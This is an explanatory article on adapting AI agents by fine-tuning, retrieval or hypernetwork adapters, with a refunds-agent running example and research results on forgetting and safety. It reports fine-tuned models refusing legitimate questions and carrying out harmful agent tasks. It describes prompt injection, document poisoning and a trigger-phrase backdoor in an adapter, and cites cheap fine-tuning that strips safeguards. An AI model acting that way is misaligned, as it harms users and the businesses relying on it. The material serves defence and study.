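# Fine-tuning, retrieval and hypernetwork-generated weights: how each adapts an AI agent and how each fails

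## What are the three ways to change what an agent knows and does?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and often a memory, so that its outputs become actions such as querying a database, sending an email or paying out money. Most agents start from a base model, a general language model trained on a broad collection of text. That text normally contains nothing about the internal prices and policies of the business that deploys the agent. It also ends at some date, and the business keeps changing its rules after that, so somebody has to get the new information into the agent.

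There are three main ways to change what an agent knows and does. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples or rewards for a narrower purpose. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model unchanged. When a request arrives, it searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the request. The newest method uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes in a document or task description and generates a small add-on for the base model.

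Other sources divide the methods differently. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* lists nine techniques, though several of them are types of fine-tuning. In a talk published by AI Engineer, the researcher Jack Morris counts RAG and putting everything into the prompt as separate methods. Grouping the methods by where the new information ends up is more useful for studying failures, because a fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt tend to go wrong in different ways.

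### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Somora's *Ako fungujú AI agenti* (Slovak for "How AI agents work") attributes an agent's autonomy to a loop of ordinary code around the model. The code sends the model instructions that describe its role as an agent and list the available tools and the parameters each one needs. The model returns either a tool request or a final answer. If it returns a tool request, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The loop repeats until the model marks an answer as final. Since that may never happen, the code also stops the loop after a set number of rounds, such as twenty.

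A model's context window is everything it can read at once: the instructions, any retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. It fills quickly. The Sociable's *Why AI Agents Still Forget* cites a figure from the agent Manus of about 100 input tokens for every output token. The ratio is high because a tool may return a whole web page when the model's next output is only a short request for another tool.

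A language model handles text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of layers that multiply them by large tables of numbers called weights. The model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Embeddings are also used in retrieval. An embedding model can turn a whole passage into one list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects, so a program can search by comparing lists instead of matching words.

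The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them gradually until the outputs become useful. The standard procedure relies on gradients. A program gives the model a text whose continuation is already known and checks how much probability the model assigned to the correct next token. It then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would raise that probability, and moves each weight a tiny step that way. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on narrower examples. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write its aim as making this sum as large as possible over all the training examples:

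Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the request, y_t is the token at position t in the desired answer, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so the loss is large when the model gives the right token a very low probability. For example, if the right response begins with the token "escalate", the loss for that token is 2.30 when the model gives it a probability of 10% and 0.11 when the model gives it 90%. Training lowers the loss, but it can also overwrite earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

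A conventional model's weights stay fixed after training. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) points out that a deployed model therefore cannot learn from the facts and corrections that users supply. The model must process this information again in the prompt of every request, and it retains none of it when the request ends.

A team can add something new to an agent by changing the base weights, attaching an adapter (a small extra set of weights) to an unchanged base model, or putting text into the context window. Fine-tuning can change the base weights or train an adapter. A hypernetwork generates an adapter, and retrieval adds text to the context window. Engineers can also rewrite a tool, for instance so that the payment code rejects any amount above a cap. This limits what the agent can do without changing what the model knows.

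### How a LoRA adapter works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, matters for both fine-tuning and hypernetworks. Take one matrix W from the many in a model. Full fine-tuning may alter every number in it. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + αBA

W' is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses, B and A are two much thinner matrices, and α is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts. (Hu and colleagues write the multiplier as α/r, where r is the rank, a number explained below. The formula here folds the division into a single constant, which is also how *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes α.)

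Suppose W has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the adapter has rank 8. Then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A turns the 4,096 input numbers into 8 numbers, and B turns those 8 into 4,096 outputs. The rank is the count of numbers passed from A to B, so every change the adapter makes to this layer's output is computed from just those 8 numbers.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Its example uses the same sizes as this matrix and adapter, which give 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so the adapter is 0.39% of its size.

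Hu and colleagues hypothesized that such a small correction could be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", even when the weights themselves do not. In their experiments on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two sufficed where the full rank was 12,288. This result applies to the tasks they tested and doesn't show how much new factual material an adapter of a given rank can hold.

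Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. The file saved after training is small. For GPT-3 at rank 4, with adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut it from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

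A firm can use the file in two ways. It can merge the correction into W, which adds no delay when the model runs, and later switch adapters by subtracting BA and adding the product of another pair of matrices. Or it can keep the adapter separate and choose one for each request. Hu and colleagues concede that merging makes it awkward to process requests for different tasks in one batch, while choosing an adapter per request suits cases where speed is less critical. A company that wants one adapter per client will face this trade-off early.

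### One policy change by three routes

Suppose a software firm runs a refunds agent for two retailers, North and South. The agent reads a shopper's complaint, looks up the order, and either pays a refund or passes the case to a human. For both retailers, it may pay up to $500 without approval. It also uses each retailer's price list to calculate partial refunds, and neither retailer may see the other's list. One Monday the limit drops to $200, and that afternoon a shopper asks for a $350 refund on a broken coffee machine.

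With fine-tuning, the firm first writes examples of the new rule in action. A request for $150 leads to a payment, a request for $350 leads to a handover, and a few cases at $199 and $201 mark the boundary. A training run then makes those responses more likely. Snowflake's *Fine-Tuning Has Changed* explains that gradient updates make the model more likely to reproduce the patterns in its examples when it receives a related input, so the firm hopes the rule will also cover amounts not in the examples. The run may alter all the weights or only the A and B of an adapter, and either way the firm gets a new file to load into the agent. When the $350 request comes in, the context window contains no mention of a limit, because the rule is stored only in the changed weights.

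With retrieval, an employee opens the refund policy and lowers the approval threshold from $500 to $200. An indexing program splits the document into passages and stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. When a shopper's request arrives, the program computes its embedding and compares it with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It then copies the closest passages into the prompt. Adaptive Recall's *Beyond RAG* reports that most teams deploy this basic design. The prompt now contains both the rule that refunds above $200 need approval and the shopper's request for $350, so the model outputs a handover. The model's weights haven't changed, so the program has to find the passage again for the next shopper.

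The hypernetwork route requires a developer to have already trained a hypernetwork to turn documents into adapters. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes this training as a one-time step, after which each new adapter needs only a single forward pass, a run from input to output that uses little compute and no gradient steps. On Monday the firm feeds the edited policy to the hypernetwork, which outputs the numbers for A and B. The agent loads this adapter and handles the $350 request with no policy text in its prompt. A public demonstration of one such system, *SHINE*, works this way on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. Visitors can compare the answers with those the same model gives when it has the document in its prompt or has no document. If the limit changes again, the firm runs the hypernetwork on the new text, and nobody has to write training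 examples.

### Reliability, security and "leaking context"

A reliability failure occurs when an agent does the wrong thing in ordinary use, such as when the refunds agent pays the $350 because it still applies the old limit. In a security failure, somebody obtains information or control they have no right to, as when a buyer at South sees North's prices or a shopper manipulates the agent into an oversized refund. Reliability and security need different tests. A high score on typical requests is good evidence of reliability but rather weak evidence of security, because an attacker can keep trying until one unusual request works.

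People use the phrase "leaking context" for two unrelated faults. In context loss, the agent lacks or overlooks information it needs. In data exposure, information reaches someone not entitled to it.

Much of the recent discussion of RAG and context concerns the first fault. VentureBeat's *Hypernetworks and AI agent autonomy explained* (June 19, 2026) brought the contrast between fine-tuning, retrieval and hypernetworks to business readers. It opens with agents that stall in production because a human has to keep adding to their context. XOOMAR, in *RAG's Context Trap Forces Hypernetwork Agents Into View*, summarises the complaint by saying that RAG systems can "lose the very context they were meant to supply". The Executive Brief's *Nace’s 90/10 agent split runs on demand hypernetwork adapters* explains that a search can miss the relevant passage, or a point can get lost in the middle of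 a long prompt, and the answer still looks as confident as a correct one. Neither summary mentions the possibility of one client's data reaching another, so this debate is not evidence about the confidentiality of RAG.

Context loss can happen even when the information is still in the agent's context window. The Sociable reports a developer's account of an agent with a million-token window that still repeated steps it had finished, fetched data it already had, and sometimes ignored tool results in the window. In the refunds case, the agent could still pay $350 even with the $200 rule in its prompt.

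Data exposure is the worry for North and South. Beacon's *What Building Enterprise AI Taught Us About Why Agents Fail* describes agents "bleeding context across accounts and regions" when their builders leave out the boundaries between clients. Beacon says it has seen this happen in production, but it sells business software and gives no numbers, so its account shows at most that the fault occurs. Its main example is an agent applying one client's rule to another client. If South later sets a $100 limit and the agent starts enforcing it on North's shoppers, that is a reliability failure, though it may not reveal anything secret. The same fault would expose data if it carried South's price list to North. Beacon also warns that an agent with looser permissions than the platform it runs on opens a second way into the data, whether or not anyone intended it.

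All of this can happen without an attacker. Three terms recur in discussions of deliberate attacks. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in a shopper's complaint that the agent obeys as though the firm had written it. Poisoning means planting false or harmful material in training data or a document store, such as a forged policy page that gives the refund limit as $5,000. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or adapter that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, an adapter could apply the $200 limit correctly in every test the firm runs, but approve any amount when a complaint contains a particular odd phrase.

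## Why does fine-tuning make an agent forget?

Fine-tuning makes a model forget because the same weights produce both its old and new behaviour. Training changes those weights to improve the model's answers on the new examples, and an ordinary training run includes no check on how this affects the rest of its behaviour.

### Interference in shared weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. On the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. On the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model outputs 1. Because the second input number is zero, the second weight has no effect on this answer and its gradient is zero. Training therefore changes only the first weight, raising it to 3, which makes the new answer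 right. On the old input, the model now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

Training on both examples instead settles at (3, -1), because the new task needs the first weight to be 3 and the old task needs the two weights to add up to 2. Both answers are then right, so two weights are enough for both tasks. The model forgot the old task because the new example carried no information about what the second weight should be.

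A language model has billions of weights and more abilities than anyone can list. If the firm trains its refunds agent on a few hundred examples of the $200 limit, the weights that change may also help the agent read dates, write polite replies and format payment requests. If any of those abilities got worse, the firm couldn't tell from the refund examples.

### Other people's answers and the model's own

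Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers that somebody else has written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write its loss as

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the example answers

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer y given the request x, and E is the average over the training set. This loss is the same per-token loss as before, summed over each answer.

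Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own answers to each request, a program scores them, and the loss becomes

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from the model itself

A is the advantage, an answer's score relative to those of other answers to the same request. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the current model writes the training text, and they call training on answers from any other source off-policy.

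The difference matters because most requests have many correct answers. For the $350 coffee machine, an employee might write "Passing this to a colleague for sign-off", while the base model would usually write "I will escalate this request for approval". Supervised training pushes the model towards the employee's phrasing along with the rule. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's usual phrasing, so long as the case reaches a human. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that outputs a single token. It proves that fitting the style of the examples can shift the classifier's decisions on what it learned earlier, even when every example is correct in meaning. The proof doesn't establish how large the effect is in a full language model.

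Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised training in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion weights. They trained it on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool calls, and also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they ran dozens of training runs with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. They measured the language model's forgetting with six standard tests of older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. Under reinforcement learning, those scores barely moved as the model improved on the new task. Supervised training reached similar new-task scores, but the old scores fell. They fell most sharply when the model was trained on maths, where even a small gain came with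 a large drop in the old scores.

They then looked for a quantity that would predict the damage. The best one was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over requests from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the base and fine-tuned models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the base model uses one phrasing 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If fine-tuning shifts these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it shifts them to 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. A firm can calculate this from refund requests alone, without a list of everything the model could do before fine-tuning.

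Much of the evidence for this predictor comes from a small image experiment. A network had to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on.

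The figure for the language models was lower, at 71%, and other groups have found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. The model learned science questions faster with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, but supervised training disrupted more of those circuits, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting. A large divergence is a reasonable warning sign, but a small one is weak evidence that the model has forgotten little.

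Reinforcement learning also needs behavior that can be scored. A program can easily check whether the agent paid or escalated a $350 request, but an apology would be harder to score.

### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The two-weight model reached (3, -1) this way. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version. Its developers supplemented their own task data with part of the base model's original post-training data and with new answers to chat and instruction-following prompts, which they generated with Nemotron 3 Super. Generated answers are useful to a firm that has downloaded a model without its training data, and the firm can choose prompts that exercise the abilities it most wants to keep.

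Replay requires extra training on things the model already knows. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that the amount of old material to replay grows as the model learns more, and that modern models go through several rounds of training, each with its own abilities to rehearse. Replay also works best for abilities that someone remembered to include in the old material.

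A penalty avoids storing old examples by discouraging change. The best-known one is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value before the new training began. F_i comes from the Fisher information and estimates how strongly the old answers depend on that weight. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. Training can therefore change weights that mattered little to the old task more freely than weights that mattered a lot.

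In the two-weight model the old input was (1, 1), so both weights get the same importance. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training ends at (2, 1). The new answer is 2 instead of 3, and the old answer is 3 instead of 2. The formula protects each weight separately, but the old task only needed their sum to stay at 2. Real models have many more weights, so the compromise may be milder, but the trade-off remains. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a penalty of this type to LoRA adapters. The penalty reduced forgetting by roughly four percentage points compared with an ordinary adapter, but stronger penalties led to less or slower learning.

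Engineers can also penalise changes in the model's outputs, usually by adding a KL term to the loss. This requires running the old model alongside the new one during training, and the effect depends on which requests the penalty covers. If it covers the old input (1, 1), the two-weight model can still reach the weights (3, -1). If it covers only the new input (1, 0), it resists the change in output that training is supposed to make.

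### Frozen weights and separate adapters

LoRA freezes the base weights, so a firm can remove an adapter and get the original model back. But while the adapter is in use, it can interfere with the agent's older abilities, as any other update can.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) published the standard early comparison of full fine-tuning and adapters, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on programming and on maths, using either full fine-tuning or adapters of rank 16, 64 or 256. They measured learning with programming and school maths problems, and forgetting with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

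After four passes through question-and-answer data about code, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the programming problems and the rank-64 adapter solved 41.7%. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7%, which an adapter needed a rank of 256 to match. On the forgetting tests, where a higher score means less forgetting, full fine-tuning ended at 41.4% and the rank-64 adapter at 50.9%. After 20 billion tokens of plain code, full fine-tuning scored higher on programming than even the rank-256 adapter (26.3% to 22.4%), but lower on the older abilities (54.5% to 61.7%).

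Adapters did less well in maths, where a rank-256 adapter forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full fine-tuning made to the weight matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times that of typical adapters. This high rank may explain why small adapters learned less, and it casts doubt on the early hope that most new tasks need only a very low-rank change.

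*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so adapters don't forget less simply because they learn less. It also found that adapters could forget more than full fine-tuning at large learning rates, where each training step moves the weights further.

A firm can also keep a separate adapter for each task or client. In the two-weight model, an adapter could add 2 to the first weight only for new-task requests, so the old input would still produce 2. This removes interference between the tasks, but the system must now choose the right adapter for each request. North and South are easy to separate because the software can identify which shop a request came from. A complaint that involves a refund, a warranty and a delivery dispute is harder to assign. And if the firm keeps retraining North's adapter,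 new training can overwrite what that adapter learned earlier.

To divide the model more finely, Lin and colleagues replaced one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of one million slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. To teach the model a new fact, they train only the slots that it reads often when processing that fact but rarely when processing ordinary text. They train as few as 500 slots at a time and freeze the rest of the model.

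Researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well. Training on one fact at a time is harsh, and full fine-tuning and LoRA learned much better from varied rewritings of whole documents, but both methods still forgot more than the sparse memory did.

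This method only works on a model with a memory layer, and the model in this experiment had one from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and also reports little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the model learned little and its school-level maths got much worse.

### Self-distillation and the learning rate

On-policy training needs scores, and many firms have only examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model in two roles. The student sees only the request x. The teacher sees the request and a worked example c in its prompt. The student writes an answer, and training brings the student's probability for each token closer to the teacher's:

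L = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

(In practice the method worked better with the two sides swapped.) This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a text as it would with the text in its prompt. The worked example shows the model what to do, but the model still writes the training text itself. On a tool-calling task, the base model chose correctly 42% of the time, and every time with the right example in its prompt. The teacher, which is the model with the example in its prompt, had a KL divergence from the base model of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised training.

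They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and then gave it the same six older tests as in *RL's Razor*. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Chemistry questions | Following instructions | Average of six older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.1 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| After self-distillation | 70.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 |

The fall from 74.3 to 35.3 should worry anyone who builds agents, because an agent depends on its written instructions. A model that has become excellent at chemistry may no longer follow a required format.

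Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took roughly four times as long. It depends on the model learning well from an example in its prompt, and with a model of three billion weights it did worse than supervised training. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though the student hadn't been given a text. The method also worked poorly for teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that hadn't done it before. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines further failures in models that already reason this way.

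Researchers now dispute the size of supervised training's disadvantage. For each method, Shenfeld and colleagues reported the settings that scored best on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this choice causes much of the forgetting. They repeated the tool-use experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised training then scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities.

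When Joshi and colleagues chose settings by both new-task gain and retention, supervised training gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on older abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The two methods gained the same on tool use. On American bar exam questions, self-distillation gained more than supervised training (26.7 points against 23.3) and lost less on older abilities (5.4 against 9.9). Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

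*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) offers one reason why smaller steps help. It derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one training step, which grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. The risk is therefore greatest at the start, when the loss on the new examples is highest, and the proposed schedule takes smaller steps on high-loss batches. The two-weight model can't show this benefit because smaller steps would still take it to (3, 1). A large model can fit the same examples in many ways, some of which cause less forgetting.

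This criticism applies more to the 2026 self-distillation results than to *RL's Razor*, which compared supervised and reinforcement learning across dozens of settings. But Joshi and colleagues give one counterexample, in which well-tuned supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. On-policy training is probably less sensitive to badly chosen settings, but it is less clear that it has a large advantage over well-tuned supervised training.

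Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor how far the weights had moved distinguished runs that caused severe forgetting from harmless ones, so they had to test the old abilities directly. Most of the forgetting appeared in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, a maths solution, a reply in a set format or a refusal of a harmful request. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly steady. Biderman and colleagues had measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, so their figures may understate how much an agent would forget.

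### When an agent stops using its tools

A model also has to write its tool calls, and heavy training on another subject can nearly eliminate its ability to do so. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its developers trained it from the general model Qwen3-32B on 1.8 million examples of formal maths. On a standard test of function calling, the base model scored 89.4% and the supervised version of the prover scored 4.6%. That version almost never made a valid call, even when instructed to use tools.

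The prover still had its tool-calling ability in some form. Chung and colleagues trained it on 100 examples in which a model searched a library of theorems before writing a proof. Its function-calling score rose to 83.8%, although the test used different tools and a different call format from the training examples. A model learning tool use from scratch would be very unlikely to reach that score from so few examples of theorem search. Blending the prover's weights with the base model's worked less well, because tool calls returned only as the proofs got worse.

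The repair also made the model call tools when it shouldn't. Part of the test offers only tools that are irrelevant to the request, so the right response is to call none. The base model got 80.0% of these cases right, and the damaged prover got 95.8%, presumably because it hardly called any tools. After training on the 100 examples, the score dropped to 21.7%, and with 18,000 examples it was still only 49.2%. Every training example had included a tool call.

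A refunds agent with this fault might issue a payment when a shopper has only asked how refunds work. To prevent this, the firm would need training examples in which the agent answers a question without issuing a payment. The prover is an extreme case, since teaching a refund policy takes far fewer than 1.8 million examples. But after any fine-tuning, the firm should test whether the agent still calls tools when it should and refrains when it shouldn't.

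### Why a trained-in refund limit goes stale

Fine-tuning is an awkward way to add a single fact such as the $200 limit. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to give false answers to other questions rose linearly as it learned them. A common conjecture is that such training teaches a model to give answers that have no basis in what it knows.

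Over-generalising is another possible cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. In the refunds agent, "$200" might appear in replies about delivery charges.

Later methods are much better at getting facts into weights. In the self-distillation work, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. After training on the articles themselves, the model gave fully correct answers to only 9% of questions. Supervised training on question-and-answer pairs raised this to 80%, and self-distillation reached 89%, close to the 91% that the same model scored with the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, which needed the new facts without mentioning them, supervised training scored 80% and self-distillation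 98%. But somebody first has to turn the facts into a lot of training material, and in this case the question-and-answer set was about five times as long as the articles.

That effort makes sense for facts that last, but the refund limit has already changed once. If the firm had trained the old $500 limit into the agent, an engineer could not simply edit the number in the weights. The firm would have to repeat the whole training run and the tests for forgetting, and the agent would keep approving the $350 refund until both were done. Even then, the agent might still apply the old limit in situations that the new examples missed, such as a shopper returning two items at $175 each.

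Dan Biderman, who led the 2024 LoRA comparison, has since co-founded Engram, which trains a team's documents into adapters. On *Memory and Continual Learning*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with the company's founders, he acknowledged that many facts change all the time and that "imprinting them into weights is a challenging thing to do". He has a commercial reason to claim the opposite, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. He said the hard part is deciding what a model should internalise and what should stay outside it. For the refunds agent, the habit of checking the limit before every payment could go into the weights, while the $200 figure stays in a document that an employee can edit.

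## How can fine-tuning make an agent unsafe?

Developers usually train a general model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when every training example is harmless, just as it can weaken maths or tool use. Fine-tuning on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. An attacker can also tamper with the training data or with a finished adapter. A firm that tests the agent only on its new task would miss most of these faults.

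### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke its safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. The damage from ordinary data is the bigger concern for a firm that isn't trying to remove its agent's safeguards.

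In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) measured that damage on two open models from 2024, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned copies of each model on datasets for tasks such as news classification, school science and general instructions, then sent every copy three sets of harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Averaged over twelve datasets, the fine-tuned copies did so for between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the set of requests.

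The effect on safety varied widely between datasets. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time after training on news classification, 40.4% after a quiz about everyday physical tasks and 85.6% after a general instruction dataset. A firm would struggle to predict these differences by reading its training data. The paper gives two very different rates, 41.7% and 8.6%, for what appears to be the same model trained on science questions, so some of the figures for single datasets may be wrong. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports from its own tests that purely harmless samples can weaken safety in instruction-tuned models.

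One possible reason is that refusing depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, an explanation Aliev and colleagues take from earlier research. A model usually continues as it began, whether it opened with "I can't help" or with the first step of a recipe. Most fine-tuning examples go straight to a helpful answer. In the refunds data, every request ends in a payment or a handover, so training rewards the agent for acting on requests and never for refusing them.

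Losing safety matters more in an agent because it acts on its answers. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned on harmless agent tasks became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. The paper proposes adding a short piece of text to the start of the agent's response to steer it towards refusing harmful requests. A program generates candidate openings and keeps those that best preserve both refusals and ordinary task performance. This helps even though it is a small change made only at the start of the response, which is some evidence for the first-tokens explanation.

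### Restoring refusals

A firm that trains its own adapter can mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data, much as replay mixes in old tasks. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, measured the effect on seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights. For each of several professional fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry, they trained one adapter only on material from the field and another on safety examples as well. The models complied with 69.8% of harmful prompts when using the field-only adapters and 1.4% when using the mixed ones. Adding the safety examples lowered accuracy on questions from the field by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

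That is a good trade for most firms. But the 69.8% figure doesn't measure how much fine-tuning reduces safety, because none of the seven models had been trained to refuse requests before they were fine-tuned.

Mixing in safety data requires the original training data, which a firm that downloads a finished adapter seldom has. Arazzi and colleagues therefore built a translator, a network that takes the weights of an unsafe adapter and outputs weights for a safer one. It learns from pairs of adapters, with the one trained only on data from its field as the input and its twin, trained with safety data mixed in, as the target. The change that made a medical adapter safe pointed in an almost unrelated direction to the change that made a legal one safe, so a single fixed correction would not work.

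An aggressive version of the translator made the adapters much safer but lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, largely because the models began refusing legitimate questions. A gentler version preserved the models' expertise but left more harmful answers. The final system blends the two outputs, using a small routing network to set the proportions for each matrix in the adapter. On average, it cut compliance with harmful prompts from about 70% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Large models remained less safe after the repair, with compliance at 23% for Qwen2.5-72B compared with about 7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

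The translator also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public hub. Each base model needs its own translator, but once that is trained, repairing an adapter takes a single pass over its weights. Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that the translator protects against a publisher who designs an adapter to survive the translation.

HyperSafe, proposed by Aliev and colleagues, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and uses a hypernetwork to generate a safety classifier for it. An engineer runs 50 ordinary prompts from the model's own task through the model and averages its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The hypernetwork turns these averages into the weights of the classifier, a small side network about 3% to 4% of the model's size. For every later request, the classifier reads the model's activations and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the software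 sends a refusal. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on each of 18 datasets and trained a side network for each fine-tuned model in the ordinary way. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce those side networks and to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. When they tested it on models fine-tuned on other datasets, the share of harmful answers fell to about 0.1% on average and never exceeded 0.7%.

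Mean task accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 points for Qwen, but Llama's accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on both news classification and Dolly, a set of general instructions. With 10 calibration prompts instead of 50, the classifier blocked more safe requests, and accuracy on a yes-or-no quiz dropped from 86.9% to 82.3%. Another method, which retrains the model on a single safety example, also removed nearly all of Llama's harmful answers, but mean accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 54.0%.

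These results are impressive for plainly harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues did not test an attacker who rewrites requests to evade the classifier, and any request that evades it reaches a model whose refusals are still weak. An agent can also do harm in response to an innocent-looking request, for example by paying a refund on a false claim, and a classifier trained on openly harmful prompts has no obvious way to detect this.

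### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

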